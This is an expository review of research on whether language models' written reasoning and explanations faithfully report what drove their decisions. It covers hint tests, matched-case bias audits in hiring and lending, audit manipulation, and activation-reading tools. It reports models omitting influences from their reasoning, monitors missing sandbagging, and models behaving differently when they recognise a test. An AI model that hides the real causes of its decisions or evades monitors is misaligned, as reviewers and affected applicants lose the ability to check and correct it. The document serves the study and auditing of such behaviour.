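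Mehta's models nearly always said yes when asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint. He treats this as evidence that they left it out deliberately, but the evidence is weak, as he partly acknowledges, because the question itself suggests that there was a hint. A bank that told its model to list every influence could have a similar problem, because the model might mention a refugee background in every file that contains one, even when it made no difference.

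### Hints that arrive through tools

In most of these tests the hint is in the user's message. Models that work as agents also read emails, documents and search results, which can influence them just as well. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in 15 open models in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*. They asked questions with no single right answer, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied information about the user's preferences, such as liberal or conservative politics. They put the same text either in the user's message or in material returned by a tool. Some versions stated the preference directly in a summary, while others required the model to infer it from raw material such as emails or browsing history.

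When an answer matched the user's preference, the judge checked whether the model's reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. All 15 models recorded this less often when the information came through a tool than when it was in the user's message. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Models also recorded it less often when they had to infer the preference. Instructing models to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between tool and user-message information for seven models and widened it for four. In some cases, the gap narrowed only because models disclosed their use of information in the user's message less often.

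In some of the silent cases, the answer may have matched the preference by coincidence. Every scenario appeared with both of the opposing preferences, so a model that ignored them and always took the same side would match half the time. Across the conditions, 43% to 58% of answers matched. Gema and colleagues counted only cases in which the same model had stayed neutral without the information. This makes coincidences less likely but doesn't rule them out, since a model may take a side on one run and stay neutral on another.

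GPT-5.6-Luna also served as a monitor to detect answers tailored to the user. Its accuracy was measured as the chance that it rated a tailored answer higher than an untailored one, so guessing would score 0.5. It scored 0.71 to 0.73 when it read both the reasoning and the answer. Reading the reasoning as well as the answer raised the score by at most 0.02 when the tailoring drew on information in the user's message, and by no detectable amount when the information came from tools.

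### Contradictory answers

Planted hints are artificial, so researchers have also looked for false reasons in models' answers to ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models to compare two things and then reversed the question. A model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked in a separate conversation whether the second is longer than the first. If it keeps doing this and gives a plausible argument each time, a preference for saying yes is probably a real reason that the arguments leave out.

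The best models rarely did this. Of 4,834 question pairs, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning answered 2 unfaithfully (0.04%) and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 7 unfaithfully (0.14%). Some newer and stronger models did worse than their predecessors.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed to mention 75% of the hints it used, but this doesn't conflict with its result on the reversed questions. The hint test covers only answers that the hint changed, while the reversed-question test covers every pair, including the many that the model got right. Arcuschin and colleagues also set strict thresholds for calling a pair unfaithful. Their method can find only biases that produce contradictions, so it would miss a model that consistently rejected refugees and always cited their debts.

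### Tests that alter the reasoning

Another approach is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes with it. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham, Chen and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer. If the later sentences made no difference, the model had probably settled on its answer before writing them. The researchers warned that such post hoc reasoning can still be accurate, and that reasoning that affects the answer can still be unfaithful.

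In *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models*, Liu, Williams-King and colleagues (2026) checked such tests on models they had trained to have known faults. They used three kinds of puzzle that a small model could rarely solve without reasoning. One version of the model learned to write reasoning for an answer already given in the prompt, another learned to write in a code, and a third learned to write about an unrelated problem.

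They then measured how much the probability of the model's answer fell after each of three changes: removing the reasoning, paraphrasing it or replacing it with irrelevant text. If p is the original probability and p′ the probability without the reasoning, the score for necessity is

(log p − log p′) / −(log p + log p′).

The score is about 0.91 if removing the reasoning lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, and zero if the probability doesn't change. Removing the reasoning identified the post hoc model, paraphrasing identified the one that wrote in code, and irrelevant text identified the third model, although some of these signals were weak or faded during training.

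The post hoc result was almost guaranteed, because the prompt still contained the correct answer after the researchers removed the reasoning, so the model could answer with little or no reasoning. A bias towards an answer is harder to detect when it doesn't appear in the model's output. Removing the reasoning can also confuse a model that has always had it, which makes the reasoning look more important than it was.

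Researchers can also plant a false step in a model's reasoning instead of removing it. *RFEval* describes "silent corrections", in which a model abandons such a step without acknowledging the change. Its comparisons within model families suggest that reinforcement learning can make reasoning less faithful. *Thought Branches* (2025) proposes letting the model continue from different points in its original reasoning to find where an unmentioned hint has its effect. The hint might distort one early sentence or slightly bias many sentences.

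All these tests show whether the written reasoning contributed to the answer. They can't show that it includes everything that did.

### Whether an incomplete reason is an unfaithful one

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the planted-hint test treats incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out. In their tests on three small models, at least 80% of the chains of thought failed to mention the hint that had changed the answer. But many of these passed other tests of faithfulness. For example, when they replaced the reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% in one.

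They also asked each question many times. If a model omits the hint only because each chain of thought is selective, some of its chains of thought should mention it. When the hint was about a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts mentioned it was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or hints marked with black squares.

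A model that mentions a hint in only 13% of its responses has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶), but a loan officer who reads one explanation has only a 13% chance of seeing it mentioned. A bank could generate many explanations for one file and look for factors that appear only occasionally.

Their best evidence comes from mixing inputs. They gave the model the original question, without the hint, together with reasoning it had written after seeing the hint. They then measured the difference

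P(hinted answer | reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer | reasoning written without it).

When the hint was the professor's opinion, this measure was above zero in every small model and task, even though the reasoning did not mention the professor, so the text carried part of the hint's influence. When metadata contained the answer, more of the influence bypassed the reasoning. The judge that decided whether a text mentioned the hint was poor, with 36% precision and 31% recall, but the other tests' results held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only texts that contained none of the hint's words.

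They are right that a missing hint doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false or useless. But if faithfulness comes in degrees, an explanation that omits the factor that changed the answer is less faithful than one that includes it. Their evidence also includes reasoning that argues for the professor's answer without mentioning the professor, which should worry a reviewer. That resembles the motivated reasoning that training produced in other models. The text had an effect, but a reader would have learned nothing from it about where the argument came from.

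### When the model needs its reasoning

Emmons and colleagues (2025) interpret the failures more hopefully. Most test questions are easy enough for a model to answer without writing anything, so its chain of thought may only rationalise an answer it has already computed. If a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the model has to write out the important steps, where a monitor can read them. Anthropic made a similar point about its own test, whose questions did not require a chain of thought. However, its models tended to mention hints less often on harder questions, so difficulty alone isn't enough to make a model write out what led to its answer. When a hint supplies an answer to copy, the model can answer even a very hard question without reasoning.

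Some evidence supports the argument that a model's reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. According to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026), Baker and colleagues found that monitors reading the chain of thought reliably caught models cheating on programming tasks, but Li and Siegel got mixed results for models that underperformed on purpose. The paper also reports cases in which a monitor failed even though the model demonstrably needed its reasoning. Rationalisation can't explain those failures, so a monitor can miss what matters even in reasoning the model needed.

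The argument also applies better to some tasks than to others. A model that plans a long attack on a computer system probably has to write down parts of the plan. But rejecting a loan application takes one word, and the applicant's background can affect that word without the model working anything out in writing.

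## Detecting unstated factors by comparing matched cases

A loan officer who reads one rejection can check the applicant's debt and the bank's policy, but cannot tell whether the model would approve someone else with the same debt. Finding out requires a matched-case test, in which the officer gives the model two versions of a file that differ in one factor and compares the decisions. Unlike a planted-hint test, in which the researcher invents the influence, a matched-case test can use factors that already appear in ordinary applications.

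### Why one explanation is not enough

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a company that explains its automated decisions to a nightclub bouncer. Suppose the bouncer turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their white shoes. Someone he rejects can see that their own shoes are white, but not whether he lets in other people wearing white shoes.

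Le Merrer and Trédan proved that a single decision and its explanation can't expose this kind of lie. A company can decide with a model that uses a forbidden factor, then build a second model that uses only permitted factors and gives the customer the same answer, and explain the second model instead. Such a model is easy to find because half of all possible yes-or-no rules based on permitted factors give any particular customer the answer she received. The company can build a new one for each customer.

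The lie does leave a trace. If the forbidden factor matters, there must be two possible customers who are alike in every permitted respect and get different decisions. Le Merrer and Trédan call them an incoherent pair. To see how hard such pairs are to find, they trained 30 small neural networks on data about 1,000 German bank customers and swapped details between customers. Swapping four sensitive details at once changed the credit rating in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and status changed it in 0.27%. If each pair has a probability p of exposing the model, the chance that n pairs expose it is

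1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Le Merrer and Trédan estimate that a customer would need between 160 and 2,555 pairs to be 99% confident. Those figures correspond to 99.9% confidence, and 99% would take between 107 and 1,704. Both ranges are far more than one customer can try, and a company can block anyone who sends too many requests.

Companies can also mislead people with a general account of how a model works. *Fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues, 2019) used that word for promoting the false impression that a model respects ethical values. It showed that short lists of rules can closely match an unfair model's decisions but look considerably fairer. *Washing The Unwashable* (Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, 2022) introduced a way to detect this by checking how often the simple rules agree with the real model in each group. Honestly made rules make similar errors in both groups, while fairwashed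 rules make different errors in each group to even out the totals. But rules that imitate an unfair model imperfectly can look fairer than the model even if nobody intended that. The method also needs the real model's decisions about many people, so it can't help someone who knows only the decision about herself.

### Realistic hiring prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports matched-case tests on hiring. Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés and asked whether to interview each candidate. Each résumé had two versions that differed only in the name and pronouns, which suggested that the candidate was Black or white, or a man or a woman. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate.

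With short, simple prompts, those instructions kept the gaps in interview rates close to zero. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The gaps grew to as much as 12 percentage points. The models consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men, even after the researchers removed the passages about diversity from the company description. An employer that had tested only the simple prompt would have wrongly concluded that its model was unbiased.

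Telling three commercial models to reason before answering made the gap disappear, but also telling them to be highly selective brought it back. Karvonen and Marks searched the reasoning for keywords and had GPT-4o read it, and found no case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason. They looked most closely at Claude Sonnet 4, which had learned to reason through reinforcement learning and favoured Black and female candidates by 10 to 11 points. Its decision changed with the candidate's identity on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned this.

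In one of their examples, Claude received the same résumé under the names Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times, Claude listed about 20 years of IT experience, mostly in the military or government, and criticized the formatting. It decided Williams's core skills were transferable and she deserved an interview. It rejected Baker on the stated grounds that his background and lack of experience at a modern technology company might keep him out of the top tier. A reviewer who saw either answer alone would probably accept it. The names differ in both race and gender, so this pair can't show which mattered.

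Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the bias from inside four open models. As a model reads, it represents the text as long lists of numbers. The researchers found the direction in which these numbers differ, on average, between texts about Black people and texts about white people, and did the same for gender. They then moved the numbers to the midpoint along each direction while the model read a résumé. For one direction, the correction is

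v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v is the list of numbers, u is the direction (scaled to length 1) and b is the midpoint.

The gaps usually fell below 1 point and were always below 2.5. The correction also worked when the only clue to race was membership in a college alumni group, such as Morehouse's, a historically Black college. The researchers had derived the directions from a separate set of texts, so this is good evidence that the models were responding to race rather than to something else about the colleges.

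The correction lowered scores on MMLU, a test of academic and professional knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It also raised the share of candidates that one model, Gemma 3 12B, accepted in the realistic setting from 53.5% to 67.0%, so an employer would have to check what else had changed. The correction doesn't make explanations more faithful, but it aims to stop the model from considering the unstated factor, which may be better than having the model disclose it. Most customers of commercial models can't use the correction because it requires changing the numbers inside the model.

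### Searching for factors automatically

Karvonen and Marks knew in advance that they wanted to test race and gender. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the choice of factors as well as the tests. Their method works like this:

1. Sort the files into 10 groups of similar ones and show three from each group to a language model, which proposes factors that might influence a decision. It sees the files but not the decisions.
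2. Have another model write two versions of each file, one that promotes the factor and one that removes or reverses it. A third model checks a sample of the pairs, and the factor is out if fewer than 75% of them isolate it well.
3. Ask the model under test to decide the original files. If it cites the factor as a reason in more than 30% of its responses, drop the factor, because it is not unstated.
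4. Give the model both versions of 200 files and count how often the decision flips in each direction. Double the number of files at each later stage.
5. Check the reasoning in the pairs that flipped, and drop the factor if more than 30% of those responses cite it.
6. Test whether the flips lean in one direction more than chance would explain.
7. Stop early if the evidence is already overwhelming, or if the factor has less than a 1% chance of reaching significance.

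Testing many factors complicates step 6. If a researcher tests 100 irrelevant factors at the usual 5% level, about five will seem to matter by chance. Arcuschin and colleagues therefore divided the 5% by the number of factors (the Bonferroni correction), so each of 100 factors would have to pass at the 0.05% level. Checking the results at every stage also makes false positives more likely, so they set much stricter thresholds for the early stages than for the last one. Stopping early cut the cost by about a third.

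They applied the method to seven models: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The models decided on 1,336 résumés, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The search produced 52 findings, though several describe the same factor in different words. The effects ranged from 1.5 to 6.0 percentage points and averaged 3.4. The table shows how many models had each unstated preference and the size of the effect in percentage points.

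| Whom the models favoured | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Religious minorities | none | 1 model, 3.7 | none |
| People who write fluent English | none | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | none |
| People who write formally | none | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | none |
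| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | none | none |

"None" means the search reported no unstated preference, which can happen because the models cited the factor openly. In hiring, for instance, good English raised one model's acceptance rate by 21.5 points, but the model mentioned English skill in 79% of responses.

Every gender effect favoured women and every ethnic effect favoured minorities, so these findings give no reason to think that current models reject refugees the way the imaginary bank's model does. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected, but they have no direct evidence of this.

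One pair of loan applications shows how the same fact can support either decision. The financial details were identical, but a sentence about the applicant's religion differed. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one version, treating the debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern. It approved the other, writing that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Neither response gave religion as a reason. In another pair, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude called the figure exceptionally high for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the same figure "a strong income level" and approved the loan.

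To test whether the method could find hidden biases, the researchers secretly instructed one model to favour certain applicants and hide it. The method detected 34 of 40 such biases and identified the direction of each one it detected correctly. It also correctly set aside all 40 biases that the model was told to state openly. However, a bias that comes from an explicit instruction is probably stronger and easier to detect than most biases that come from training.

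### How many files a reviewer needs

A flipped decision is weaker evidence for a language model than it would be for Le Merrer and Trédan's networks, which always give the same answer to the same input. Arcuschin and colleagues ran each version of a file only once, so some of the flips were probably due to chance. But chance should produce about as many flips in one direction as in the other. McNemar's test, which both studies used, measures how uneven the flips are. If b is the number of flips in one direction and c the number in the other, the statistic is

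(b − c)² / (b + c).

The formula uses only the pairs in which the decision changes. Suppose a bank has 2,500 loan files and makes two versions of each, one with a sentence about belonging to a minority religion and one with a sentence about belonging to the majority religion. For 200 files, the model approves only the minority version, and for 108 it approves only the majority version. The minority versions therefore have 92 more approvals, an effect of 3.7 percentage points, the same size as the one in Claude. The statistic is 92²/308, or about 27.5. The threshold at the 5% level is 3.84 for a single factor and about 12.1 for each of 100 factors after the Bonferroni correction, so this result passes both.

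Suppose a reviewer has only 100 files and finds 8 flips one way and 4 the other. The effect is slightly larger, at 4 points, but the statistic is only 4²/12, or 1.3. Twelve tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 4 about 39% of the time, so the reviewer can't conclude whether religion matters.

Arcuschin and colleagues calculated the smallest effect that the test would detect 80% of the time, assuming that 20% of pairs flip.

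| Number of pairs | Testing one factor | Testing 100 factors |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8.9 points | 13.7 points |
| 400 | 6.3 points | 9.7 points |
| 800 | 4.4 points | 6.8 points |
| 1,600 | 3.1 points | 4.8 points |

With 200 files, a reviewer would usually miss every effect found in the search by Arcuschin and colleagues. For a small lender or an employer with a few dozen applicants, finding no effect is nearly uninformative. Choosing one factor before looking at the data helps, because the reviewer then doesn't need to correct for testing many. The reviewer can also run each version of the files many times, which shows more precisely how the model treats those applicants, but not how it treats others.

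Of the 200 flips in favour of the minority version, as many as 108 could be due to chance. So the pair with opposite views of the debt ratio doesn't prove that religion decided that application, even though the 2,500 files together are strong evidence that religion affected some of them. To settle that case, the researchers would have to run both versions many times and compare the approval rates.

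For 17 of the 52 findings, the published 95% confidence interval includes zero, which seems to contradict the claim that they are significant. This is probably because the method for computing the intervals treats the two versions as unrelated samples. That makes the intervals too wide, since the comparison gets much of its statistical power from using the same file twice.

### Edits that change more than one thing

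Changing one factor in a file often changes another. The writing model made résumés longer by adding accomplishments. When it removed elite universities, it replaced Harvard with a community college and also turned a bachelor's degree into a lower one. The quality check eliminated 235 of 556 proposed factors, including age in the hiring task, because the model made candidates look older by giving them decades of extra experience. None of the sampled age pairs passed, so the search could not test for age discrimination in hiring with those résumés.

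Some edits that changed more than one factor were not screened out. In Arcuschin and colleagues' example for formal tone, the casual applicant wants a loan for a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wants a holiday with his family. Gemma 3 27B approved only the second, but the family may have mattered more than the tone. The edit in the Spanish example added experience of translating documents as well as the language. When the researchers tried other languages with four models, French and German had almost no effect, while Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points. This makes a general preference for languages less likely, but the comparison used only 200 pairs per language and did not correct for multiple tests.

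The bank would face this problem with its refugee applicant. The sentence about her background may also explain why her credit history is short, so deleting it would remove that explanation along with the suspected cause. A better test would replace the sentence with one saying that she arrived as a student in the same year.

Courts have a harder version of this problem when they compare employees, because they must find comparable people among the employer's existing staff. Ismael's colleagues had used patrol cars for different errands, and nobody could repeat the decision to dismiss him with only the errand changed from a job interview to a trip to the gym. Courts also usually have few employees to compare, so even a real difference in treatment may look like chance.

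### Factors that escape the search

A search can test only the factors that a person or model proposes. The proposing model received only 30 files for each task and might miss a preference that is obvious to a loan officer. A bank can add its own factors to the list. Litigation has a similar gap, because an employee who sues has to allege a particular motive and may never suspect the real one.

The search can also miss factors that it does test. When the researchers ran the loan search five times with one model, they found a preference for women every time but a preference for ethnic minorities only twice. Because the method changes one factor at a time, it will also find no effect in a file that contains two factors if either alone would be enough for a rejection. Using many different files reduces this problem, since some will contain only one of the two.

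Under the 30% threshold, a factor that a model cites in 31% of the responses where it flipped the decision is excluded from the results, even though 69% of those responses left it out. In practice, most factors were cited either in over half of the responses or in hardly any, so a threshold of 20% or 40% would give similar results.

A bigger problem is that the researchers' definition counts a factor as cited even when the model dismisses it as irrelevant. Grok 4.1 Fast often wrote about applicants' likely ethnicity, sometimes adding that it was "irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search reported no unstated preferences for Grok in university admissions, largely because it dropped 87% of the factors at step 3, before testing whether they made a difference. Grok sometimes openly cited diversity as a point in an applicant's favour, which is faithful if diversity affected the decision.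 But a model that calls ethnicity irrelevant and is influenced by it misleads the reader more than one that never mentions it. A reviewer should therefore test the factors a model denies using as well as those it leaves out.

Finally, the results cover only particular prompts and seven models from 2025. The percentages may not apply to newer models, although the method does. Karvonen and Marks's findings also suggest that a bank should repeat the test whenever it changes its instructions, even if it keeps the same model.

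### The access needed to rerun decisions

Access is a bigger obstacle than money. A reviewer needs the version of the model that made the decisions, the bank's full instructions to it and a large set of realistic files, none of which a rejected applicant has. The whole search cost Arcuschin and colleagues about $5,000, or $97 per finding. They estimate that testing 100 factors on 1,000 files would cost $80 to $200 to prepare, plus $10 to $350 for each model.

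Even an official auditor usually depends on the company for access. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2020 study of Facebook during which the company changed its algorithm without notice. The paper also cites a Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to look for fraudulent advertisements, ran the same searches itself and deleted what it found. The regulators then saw fewer fraudulent advertisements without Meta having to check all the advertisements on its site.

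A lender could do the same by giving auditors different answers from those it gives customers. Godinot and colleagues calculate that in an audit of 400 cases, split equally between two groups, a company could hide a 1-percentage-point difference in approval rates by changing two answers. A matched-case test is especially easy to cheat if the two versions arrive together, because the company can see that they are a pair and give both the same answer.

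According to *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023), an auditor who has only the company's special audit connection can't detect this manipulation, however many questions they ask. The paper recommends comparing the answers from that connection with a second source that the company doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. The two sources need not match perfectly. In a test on census data, checking 127 of 750 answers against an imperfect second source detected the manipulation 70% of the time. For a bank, the second source could be the decision letters that customers received.

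Godinot and colleagues instead propose using encryption to hide which answers the auditor reads. The company must first answer a much larger set of cases and commit to its answers. A dishonest company would then have to falsify many more answers to be confident of passing, which makes it easier to catch. The auditor could scatter matched pairs through the larger set. The procedure requires a regulator with the power to impose it, and it makes cheating harder but not impossible.

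Access is easier inside a company. A bank that runs its own model can keep the model version, the instructions and the files, then rerun a disputed decision with one sentence changed. If it keeps only the decision and the explanation, a court won't be able to test that explanation later.

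## Checking explanations by prediction, by internal activity and by training

A reviewer who can rerun a model can test its explanation by using it to predict what the model will do in a changed case, then running that case. If the bank's model rejected the applicant because of her debt, it should approve her once the debt is low enough, and deleting the sentence about her refugee background should make no difference. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) proposed judging models' explanations by their *counterfactual simulatability*, which is how much they help a reader predict what the model would do with a changed input.

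The reviewer can check such predictions even when nobody knows for certain what caused the original decision. But the result depends on which changes the reviewer tries. Someone told only that "the debt was too high" will predict well if every change concerns debt, but incorrectly when the applicant's background changes.

### The renamed parameters

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, traced a programming error to its cause in this way. Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, had to explain a 50-line animation script. The script included a function, randomNum(max, min), that computes

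floor(random × max) + min,

where random is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and floor means rounding down. Despite its name, max isn't the largest possible result. With max = 10 and min = 2, the first part is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the function returns 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, giving it as 2 to 9, for example. It usually traced the arithmetic correctly and then contradicted it in the summary. With the parameters renamed a and b and the rest of the code unchanged, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses.

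The table shows what happened with other changes.

| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Only max renamed, to a | 17% |
| Only min renamed, to offset | 7% |
| Parameters renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Request added to look for bugs | 43% |

Most of the errors depended on having both names, since replacing either one removed most of them. If Gemma relied on names that suggest a range, then other such names, like "upper" and "lower", should also mislead it, and they did, though less often.

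An AI agent ran these experiments and wrote a report on them. One of its conclusions is weaker than the rest. The agent marked as refuted the idea that Gemma was deliberately avoiding any mention of a bug, even though asking for bugs had halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of these reports to be partly wrong, so they score predictions only against the measured effects of the changes.

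### Finding behaviours and their causes

Karvonen and colleagues built a system called CHIVE to do this at scale:

1. Run the model 30 times on each of thousands of prompts, most of them from real conversations between people and chatbots.
2. Have another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question that identifies the behaviour, such as whether a response misstates the function's range.
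3. Have an agent change the prompt in roughly 10 to 15 ways and run the model 30 times on each version. A separate model answers the yes-or-no question for every response.
4. Have a judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and keep only those with at least 8 points out of 10.

An investigation of this kind costs about $1.90. A lighter version, with fewer changes and 10 responses for each, costs about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of running the model under study, but both are low enough for a bank to investigate a random sample of its decisions.

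Each investigation also produces claims that a particular change would alter the behaviour, which can be used in a prediction test. A claim counts as true if the change shifted how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the shift was 15 points or less. The false claims are hard to rule out because the agent had thought each one promising enough to test. For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations and 4,433 claims. Karvonen and colleagues kept 1,294 of these claims for their main test, dropping those with vague causes, changes that didn't work a second time, or changes that altered several things at once.

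The same procedure can catch false reasons in ordinary use, without a planted hint. Qwen3-8B, a small model that can reason before it answers, had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and it wrote in its reasoning that the show "was a big hit". The show was first on the list. When the agent moved it to the end, the model picked it in 4 of 30 responses, about the rate expected by chance. Position also influenced Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, none of whom mentioned it when they explained their choice of stockings.

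### Tools that read internal activity

Rerunning a model is the most direct way to test a cause, but researchers also want to find causes by examining its activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads and writes. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for this.

An *activation oracle* is a language model that receives another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. The user chooses a stretch of text and asks, for example, which concepts the activations for that text represent.

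A *natural-language autoencoder* consists of two models. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that description. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the two together to rebuild activations accurately, without directly rewarding descriptions for being readable or faithful.

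A *sparse autoencoder* splits an activation into features, only a few of which are active at any one point in the text. Each feature has a short label, usually written by another model based on where the feature is active.

In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. It worked either from the transcript alone or with one of the tools, which it could consult up to five times. Each score below is the chance that it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro making the predictions.

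| What the predictor could use | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result held for a second model under study, for a model that reasoned before answering, and for the full set of claims. Allowing more queries didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions for each tool. All four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had also helped develop natural-language autoencoders, so they had good reason to give the tools a fair chance.

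The predictors did use the tools' output. The natural-language autoencoder changed Opus's answer on 16% of the claims where the edit mattered and 10% of those where it didn't, mostly towards predicting no effect. Accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on the first group and rose from 74% to 81% on the second, so overall accuracy changed little.

In one case the autoencoder's descriptions suggested a plausible but false reason. A user asked what kinds of goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xQc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers. After reading the descriptions, Opus wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference, although it had leaned towards the right answer when it had seen only the transcript.

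The descriptions usually covered both the factor and the behaviour, but almost never the connection between them. Among 479 claims where the change did affect the behaviour, only three had a description stating that the factor caused the behaviour. This would be a serious gap in the loan case. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tool can reveal traits such as a user's gender or occupation, so it might well show that the bank's model had registered that the applicant was a refugee. A fair model would probably register that too, because it is in the file, so the reviewer would still need to know whether it affected the decision.

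### Why the tools had worked in earlier audits

The same kinds of tool had done well in "auditing games", in which researchers train a model to have a hidden quirk and test whether an auditor can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that AI agents with their tool outperformed agents without it at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and sometimes succeeded without seeing the model's training data.

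Karvonen and colleagues think the difference comes from how the models acquired the quirks. Narrow training on one quirk tends to leave a concept active in the model that has nothing to do with the prompt. If researchers have trained a model to keep a secret word, for instance, an auditor can look at the activations just before the model replies and find concepts that appear nowhere in the conversation. With ordinary behaviour, there may be no such concept to find. The names max and min were in the prompt, so any model reading the script would represent them.

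This explanation fits both sets of results, but others are possible. The activations may not contain enough information about causes, or they may contain it in a form that current tools miss. The test also excluded methods that change activations and observe the effect, because that comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to forecast.

Defenders of these tools say they are mainly useful for suggesting hypotheses, which people can then check in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours for which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models, without the tool's output, and asked for five guesses at the cause. In every case, that cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Karvonen and colleagues already knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions,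 which may have made guessing easier. Still, the result suggests that reviewers should ask a strong model for hypotheses before using a tool that reads activations.

The tools matter most for questions that no change to the prompt can settle, such as whether a model behaved well because it had recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases like this when auditing Claude Opus 4.6 and supported them with other methods. That support is important because reviewers have little reason to trust a tool on its own in cases they can't check if it adds nothing in the cases they can.

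Anthropic is nevertheless working on monitors that inspect activations, partly to catch misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that improving, evaluating and deploying such methods has become more urgent. This is compatible with the negative result, because a monitor that can't identify what caused the behaviour can still be useful if it flags conversations for someone to investigate.

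### Training models to predict their own changed answers

Another approach is to train models to give more accurate reasons. *Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models for consistency, distinguishes between changing a model's description of itself to fit its behaviour and changing its behaviour to fit the description. If the bank's model rejects applicants because they are refugees but gives their debt as the reason, the first kind of training would teach it to give the real reason, and the second would teach it to base its decisions on debt. A bank could also train the model to give the same decision with and without the sentence about the applicant's background, as researchers have done with statements of users' opinions. Pres and colleagues note that this can backfire, since consistency training made some experimental models more likely to agree with users.

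Karvonen and colleagues used the first kind. They showed a model one of its own past responses, described a change to the prompt, and trained it to predict, yes or no, whether the change would alter its behaviour. Qwen3-8B was trained on about 37,000 such examples and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. After training, both models predicted their own behaviour on new investigations about as well as Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts.

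The training also carried over to planted hints, which it had not included. The table shows how often the models said that removing a hint would change their answer.

| Model and hint | When the hint had changed the answer | When it had made little difference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 100% before training, 82% after | 100% before, 9% after |
| Qwen3-8B, cue in an exam question | 99% before, 83% after | 99% before, 53% after |
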